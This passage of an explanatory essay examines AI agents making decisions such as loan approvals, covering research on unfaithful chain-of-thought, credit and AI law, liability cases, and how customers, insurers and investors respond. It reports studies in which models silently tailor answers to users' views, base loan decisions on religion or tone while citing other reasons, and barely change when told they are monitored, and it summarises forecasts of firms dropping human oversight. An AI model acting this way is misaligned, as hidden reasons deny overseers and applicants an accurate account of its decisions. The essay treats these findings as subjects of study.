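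Agents may disclose even less about information they look up themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for opinions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included signs of what the user already believed. The signs came either in the user's message or through a software tool. Some were plain summaries, and others were raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

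When a model's answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether its working recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, such a record appeared less often when signs of those views came through a tool than when they came in a message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. It also appeared less often in all 15 when the signs were raw.

A model silently tailors an answer when it follows the user's views without disclosing it. A model that follows the user's views in half of its answers and discloses this in 40% of those cases silently tailors 30% of its answers (0.5 × 0.6). All 15 models silently tailored a larger share of their answers when signs of the user's views came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that increase by at most 7 percentage points.

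Dana's agent gets her credit report and bank statements as raw documents through tools, the arrangement that produced the fewest admissions in this experiment. The experiment is not an exact parallel, though, because a loan agent has no user whose opinions it might tailor its answers to.

### Models as loan officers

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having them approve or reject up to 2,500 invented loan applications. An AI system suggested features that might matter, such as the applicant's tone, and wrote two versions of each application that were supposed to differ only in that feature. If one version was approved significantly more often, the feature had influenced the model. The researchers called the influence unverbalized if the model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the pairs in which its decision changed.

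| Feature that raised approvals | Models | Increase in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

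In one pair, the two versions had identical finances but mentioned different religions. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Both explanations would look proper in a file. Across all the pairs in which religion changed the model's decision, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

These effects are small. An increase of 3.7 points is about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 applications, so religion made no difference to most applicants. The models are also no longer current, and a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended feature. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed features for that reason, but some flawed ones may have remained. Still, the method worked fairly well when the researchers tested it on a model they had secretly instructed to be biased. It caught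 85% of the hidden biases and did not mistake any openly stated ones for hidden ones.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave out a hint and still reason faithfully, which is an objection to all these experiments. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt the model to consider a fact it had overlooked, and that fact might then decide its answer. A person who checked a sum because a colleague looked doubtful would also cite the sum, not the colleague's doubt, as the reason.

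A model's written reasoning also seems to be more faithful when the model couldn't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, the part of Dana's file where the agent adds up a year of debts probably reflects fairly well how it got the total. Its explanation of why the total is too high deserves less trust, because the agent may have decided the total was too high before it started the explanation.

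### People also misreport their reasons

Loan officers would not necessarily explain their decisions more accurately. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose among four pairs of stockings without knowing the pairs were identical. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

Other researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, people noticed only 13% of the swaps. In most of the other trials, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The paper also reports pupil-size evidence that people may detect some swaps without mentioning them, so the true detection rate may be higher than 13%.

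Confidence doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, either. *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) found that people can be very sure of invented reasons when they had little basis for the decision. An officer who could have gone either way on Dana's loan may therefore give a confident explanation that is wrong.

None of this shows whether people or models explain their decisions more faithfully, because the experiments measured different things. No one seems to have tested both on loan files with the same planted hints. But outsiders can test an AI system much more thoroughly. A lender could change one sentence in 2,500 applications and rerun them overnight, while a loan officer would need months to review them again and would soon guess the purpose of the test.

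The lender could apply the same method to Dana's file by running her application 100 times with her own letter and 100 times with that letter rewritten in formal English. It should not simply ask the agent what would have changed the decision, since Arcuschin and colleagues cite work showing that models are unreliable at finding the smallest change that would alter a decision.

### The reasons that lenders owe

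In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require Dana's lender to notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low.

The official commentary on the rule requires that the reasons a lender gives an applicant "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." If an officer made the decision by judgment, the reasons must relate to the facts the officer reviewed. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice that lists "length of employment" is enough if that was a main reason.

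The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the duty to give reasons. But since July 21, the regulation has no longer recognized claims that a policy is illegal because it affects groups unequally, even if the lender didn't intend it to. Dana could previously have argued under the regulation that marking down informal English hurts immigrants. Her stronger argument now may be that the notice misstated the reason.

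If Dana lived in Vienna, she would have a right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In the leading case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the ruling that followed on February 27, 2025. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could understand it. The court suggested that the company might show how different data would have changed the result, which a lender could work out by rerunning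 Dana's file with changed data. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

*Article 86* of the AI Act gives people seriously affected by a high-risk system a separate right to ask the company using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The GDPR's right to an explanation is aimed at automated decisions, so Article 86 is most useful when a person, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision with an AI system's advice.

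It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives August 2, 2026 as the act's general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can use the right.

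### Someone who answers for the decision

An AI agent can't pay damages or lose a license, so only the people and companies around it can be held accountable for its decisions. A human loan officer can be disciplined for a mistake, although the employer usually pays for it.

The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to arrange competent human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. For lenders, this duty also starts in December 2027. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart will not prove the oversight is real. It wants to see a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger a review, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

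Even a named reviewer may have little control over the decision. Someone who must sign 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to read Dana's letter and check it against her bank statements.

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible when nobody reviewed what software did. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but Air Canada refused to pay him the discount.

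In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had given a customer a wrong answer. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and it rejected that argument. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a simple case may not require an explanation of why an AI system made an error. The tribunal needed to establish only that the chatbot had given the wrong answer and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

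*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the company that supplies the software is also liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and a federal judge in California considered this a plausible sign that no person had read the application.

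Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court wanted to avoid a situation where neither the employer nor its supplier was liable.

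No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, reports that on May 16, 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, which lets Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from policies that merely have unequal effects. In June the court ruled on another motion to dismiss and let some claims proceed, but the law firm Duane Morris notes that this was not a ruling on the merits.

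If Mobley's theory succeeds, Dana might be able to sue both the lender and the company that supplied the lending agent. That would depend on how much of the decision the lender had handed over, and on whether courts extend the theory from employment to credit.

### AI output as evidence

If Dana's case went to trial, the lender might offer an AI system's report as evidence that she was likely to default. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires a party that calls a human expert to show that the testimony would help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A party that submits machine output without an expert may be able to avoid this test.

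A proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, machine-generated evidence would have to meet the Rule 702 requirements whenever they would apply to the same evidence from a witness, with an exemption for the output of basic scientific instruments. A plausible explanation written by the system would do little to satisfy this rule, because the judge would want evidence that the method gives reliable results.

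The rule is not in force. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the law firm Proskauer reports that the committee in charge of federal court rules sent the proposal back in June for revision and further study. Critics had called it overbroad or premature, according to Lexvisio (2026). The drafters scheduled a meeting with technical experts for October 15.

### Whether a plausible reason is enough

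Hannan and Freeman wrote that an organization's account of its decisions must be consistent but need not be true. Suppose an investigator runs Dana's file 100 times with each version of her letter, and the agent approves her 20 times with her own version and 70 times with the formal one. Her debts are the same in both, so the notice citing her debts gave a plausible reason but left out an important one, the way her letter was written.

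| Who is checking | What they want to know | Whether Dana's notice would pass |
|---|---|---|
| US credit regulator | Which factors the lender actually considered | No, if tone was a main reason |
| EU court or data protection authority | What procedure the lender actually applied | No |
| US court, on a claim of intentional discrimination | Whether the stated reason hides an illegal one | Doubtful, since a false reason can itself be evidence of discrimination |
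| US court, on a claim like Mobley's | Whether the system's results were worse for a protected group | The notice would matter little |
| Company auditor | Whether the accounts are right | Probably, if anyone looked at it |
| Federal bank supervisor, under the 2026 guidance | Nothing specific, because the guidance excludes AI agents | The guidance sets no test |

The 1984 remark applies best to the auditor. It never accurately described credit law, since Congress began requiring US lenders to give specific reasons in 1976. In practice, however, a consistent account of a human decision was usually enough, because Dana could not have proved that a loan officer disliked her letter.

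AI makes such proof possible, so an AI-run lender could fail a test that lenders with human officers have rarely faced. But Dana can't run the test, because only the lender and perhaps its supplier have the agent's instructions, tools and logs. She would need a regulator or court to order access while the model was still available.

The lender could run the test itself and correct its notices before anyone complains. But if it finds that tone matters and does nothing, its own results may become the best evidence against it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the lender not to run the test.

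## How customers, investors and insurers have responded

In Hannan and Freeman's theory, outsiders such as borrowers and investors decide whether a lender like Dana's survives. Companies have used AI agents long enough for us to see how some of these outsiders react, but researchers disagree about the long-term effects of competition.

### Two forecasts

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells an explicitly hypothetical story in which people check AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct anything, companies drop the checks to save money. They then give the AI open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose to companies that go along, because in the story AI is "cheaper, more efficient, and more reliable" than human labor.

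In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind as AI gets better and faster at making decisions. Some of their reasons have little to do with the quality of AI's work. Employers pay taxes and social contributions on wages but not on software. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people for it, which makes it harder to return the work to people later. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

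The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, expect much slower change where mistakes have serious consequences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which limited its value as a warning.

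Both sides think competition punishes firms that perform worse. They disagree about whether AI without close supervision will make expensive mistakes and whether the firm responsible will have to pay for them. On average, a human check on a decision saves the firm the chance that it catches an error, times the damage the error would cause, times the share of that damage the firm would pay for. A $5 check saves the firm money only if that amount is more than $5.

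| Operation | Chance of an error | Damage | Firm's share | Average saving per check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | 1 in 50 | $100 | 100% | $2 | Drop the check |
| Hospital pharmacy | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 100% | $100 | Keep it |
| Pharmacy with much better AI | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | 100% | $1 | Drop it |
| Pharmacy that rarely has to pay | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 1% | $1 | Drop it |

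Hendrycks expects AI to move most work into the third row. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risky work to stay in the second row for a long time, partly because engineers can't learn quickly from mistakes that hurt people. The two also recognize the danger in the last row. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs.

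A clean record is a weak reason to drop the check. By the rule of three, a pharmacy that makes 200 decisions a day for a year without an error can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 24,000, so errors could still cause an expected $41 of damage per decision. The pharmacy might still gain a competitive advantage by dropping the check, because it would save money immediately and might not make its first serious error for more than a year.

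Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that markets punish carelessness comes from driverless cars. Waymo, which they consider the most cautious of four companies, has the best safety record. Cruise lost its permits and later shut down, and Uber sold its driverless car unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. They think safety helped cause these outcomes, but four companies are too few to establish that, and Waymo also had Alphabet's money. They contrast driverless cars with social media, where it is hard to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm, so companies have had less reason to be careful.

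Hendrycks also describes a different kind of selection from Hannan and Freeman's. His is about which AI designs spread, and a design can spread because companies copy it from one another, even if the companies that use it fail as often as others.

### What customers punish

Customers often say they want to deal with a person. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53% said they would consider switching to a competitor over it. CX Dive cites surveys by Verint and Five9, which both sell customer service software. Verint found that more than two-thirds of customers had had a bad experience with a chatbot, most often because it couldn't answer their questions. Five9 found that 86% considered empathy and human connection more important than a quick response. Vendors choose their questions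 with their products in mind, and none of these surveys shows how many customers actually left.

In a field experiment reported in "Machines vs. Humans" (2019), Xueming Luo and three colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a person or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not identify itself as a chatbot, it sold as much as the company's skilled salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it did so at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80%.

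The customers in that experiment were reacting to the label, since the undisclosed chatbot had performed well. This is a problem for the theory's assumption that clients reward reliable performance. It also gives companies a reason to hide their use of AI, and customers who don't know that a service is AI-run can't leave because of it.

Job applicants seem less averse to AI. Hannan and Freeman count prospective employees among the outsiders who test an organization. In "Voice AI in Firms" (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A person interviewed some applicants and an AI voice agent interviewed others, but human recruiters made every hiring decision. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month after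 starting. These results may not extend to customer service, because a short structured interview is easier to standardize than a complaint about a missing payment.

In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes. Many then refused to rely on the model even though they had seen it outperform the person.

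But people may blame the company less. In "When Algorithms Fail" (2021), Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi found that consumers judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm caused a harmful error than when a person did, because they held the algorithm less responsible. The two findings are compatible, since a customer might refuse to use a bank's chatbot again and still keep an account there.

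One company's error can also damage trust in others. In "Algorithmic Transference" (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about public services. After reading about an algorithm's failure in one place, participants expected algorithms elsewhere to fail too. They generalized much less from one human official to another, because they considered algorithms more alike than people. If customers think this way about shops, a reliable AI-run refund desk will lose business because of a rival's mistakes, and selection will do little to separate good AI-run operations from bad ones.

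### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that replaced people with AI and then partly reversed itself. It stopped hiring in 2023 and announced in early 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Gizmodo reports that its workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000, a drop that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed to natural attrition.

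*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna began recruiting human agents again that May. Siemiatkowski said the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality," and he promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The hiring began with only two freelance agents in a pilot project. Klarna said it was still "AI-first" and would not replace employees who left.

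Klarna then continued to shrink its workforce, reporting in February 2026 that it had 49% fewer employees than in late 2022 and 104% more revenue. It credited much of this to AI. By then the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. These are the company's own claims, and it had reason to make its AI look good because it went public in September 2025. An outside engineer who tested the chatbot in 2024 found that it made nothing up but mostly recited help pages and quickly passed him to a person, which suggests that people were still handling the hard cases.

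In late July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service employees because it had a new AI voice bot to sort incoming calls. It reversed the decision within weeks. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports, but according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025), calls had increased and managers had to schedule overtime. On August 21, after weeks of pressure from a union, the bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong about the jobs. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reports that staff could keep their jobs, move to others or leave voluntarily.

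Commonwealth Bank kept expanding its use of AI. In July 2026, it was extending an agent that directs customers to the right kind of help (iTnews, *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). The union counts more than 1,000 jobs cut that year, while the bank says over 500 of the people affected moved to other roles (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). AI explains only part of the cuts. In one round of about 120, automation directly affected six positions (Henderson, *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, 2026).

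Klarna changed course because its chief executive thought service had suffered, and Commonwealth Bank because it had misjudged the workload and its employees objected, so neither case clearly shows clients removing an unreliable organization. Both companies could still find people to do the work. Later reversals will be harder if Kulveit and colleagues are right that firms will stop training people for jobs they expect to automate.

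### How widely companies use agents

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling up AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

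McKinsey counts a system as an agent if it can plan and carry out several steps by itself, whether or not a person approves its decisions, so these shares don't measure how many companies have AI-run operations. Agent use within any one function is also much less common. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's figures as 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Low use in manufacturing fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about costly errors, but language models are also less useful for running machines.

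Financial results have not kept pace with adoption. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. In 2025, 32% had expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported in 2026 that it had.

Fear of competitors may explain why companies keep adopting AI anyway. Ivanova cites a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI. In it, 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits, and only one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of competitive pressure, but here it comes from what executives believe about their rivals, whose AI projects may be doing no better.

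### What insurers will cover

Insurers have to price the risk of failure, so their terms are more informative than most opinions about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers (AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley) had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. Other insurers have limited what they will pay, and a few sell cover designed for AI.

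| Arrangement | Terms |
|---|---|
| Standard forms from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for US insurers, for use from January 2026 | Insurers may exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI |
| Berkley's proposed exclusion for management and professional liability | No cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI |
| Limits within ordinary professional policies | A policy for $5 million might pay only $25,000 for AI losses, according to a broker quoted in the Financial Times in 2025 |
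| Armilla's policy, sold through Lloyd's of London since 2025 | Pays legal costs and damages if an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it |

Berkley's wording is so broad that a firm could lose cover over a decision in which AI played only a small part. Verisk's forms may matter less to a refund desk, because ordinary general liability insurance rarely covers a purely financial mistake such as a wrong refund. The forms are also optional, so their existence doesn't show how many companies have lost cover.

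Insurers worry most about many customers having the same failure at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI supplier's mistake that caused thousands of losses together. As with the 1,000 copied agents, shared errors don't change the average loss, but they make the losses happen at the same time. If 1,000 firms with the same insurer used the same model and each lost $1 million when it failed, the insurer would owe $1 billion in one year.

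Armilla's policy comes close to insuring reliability in Hannan and Freeman's sense. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time when Armilla assesses it and later falls to 85%. The policy could pay for the resulting claims, but it would not pay merely because a chatbot made a mistake, since Armilla expects some mistakes. A chatbot that was right 85% of the time from the start would have met expectations. To make a claim, a firm also needs records of its system's past performance, so the insurer is testing accountability too.

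The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own safety standard. If lenders or large clients begin to require such insurance, firms that can't document how their agents perform will have trouble raising money or winning contracts, even if they have never had an accident.

### What share prices show

Investors began backing automation before companies had any results to show. In "Generative AI and Firm Values" (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang compared companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by about 0.4 percentage points a day.

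Investors responded less favorably to earlier announcements. "Impact of Artificial Intelligence Investment on Firm Value" (Lui, Lee and Ngai, 2022) covers 62 US-listed companies that announced investments in AI between 2015 and 2019. The companies' share prices fell by an average of 1.77% on the day of the announcement. The technology was different then, and 62 companies is a small sample. Neither study measured how reliable the companies' AI was, so both show what investors expected rather than how the AI performed.

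Investors react quickly when a failure threatens a company's survival. Knight Capital's shares lost about three-quarters of their value in the two days after its trading software failed. It is much harder to tell from a share price how investors judge ordinary AI service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Hits First $1 Billion Revenue Quarter as Banking Users Double* reports that Klarna's shares fell 15% before trading opened in February 2026, after it announced a quarterly loss. But City AM's *Klarna delivers $1bn quarter but shareholder returns take beating* reports that the company blamed its losses mainly on money it had to set aside for new loans, which is unrelated to its chatbot.

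### Why adoption is not yet selection

Agents could spread widely without selection favoring the organizations that use them, partly because suppliers may be charging less than their services cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions. If the refund desk saves $5 of a clerk's time on each request and pays $2 in model fees, it gains $3 per request, but it would lose $1 if the fees tripled. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents already say that operating costs limit their use of AI. However, prices for any given level of ability have been falling and may keep falling, so the advantage could be permanent.

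The records are also too short and too few. If 5% of ordinary firms and 6% of AI-run firms closed each year, a researcher would need to follow about 8,000 firms of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most companies that use agents have used them for less than three years, and few let them run a whole operation.

Surveys make the results of using AI look better than they are because they reach only companies that still exist. If 100 companies hand their customer service to AI, 40 become more profitable and 20 close, a later survey of the remaining 80 will show that half of them benefited. News reports can mislead in the other direction, since a well-known company that rehires people is more newsworthy than one that keeps its chatbot.

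Some of the people harmed by AI's mistakes are not customers, so they can't switch providers. A job applicant whom an employer's software wrongly rejects was never the software company's client. Someone whose disability benefits an algorithm miscalculates can't apply to another government. Their losses don't reduce the operator's revenue unless a court or regulator steps in.
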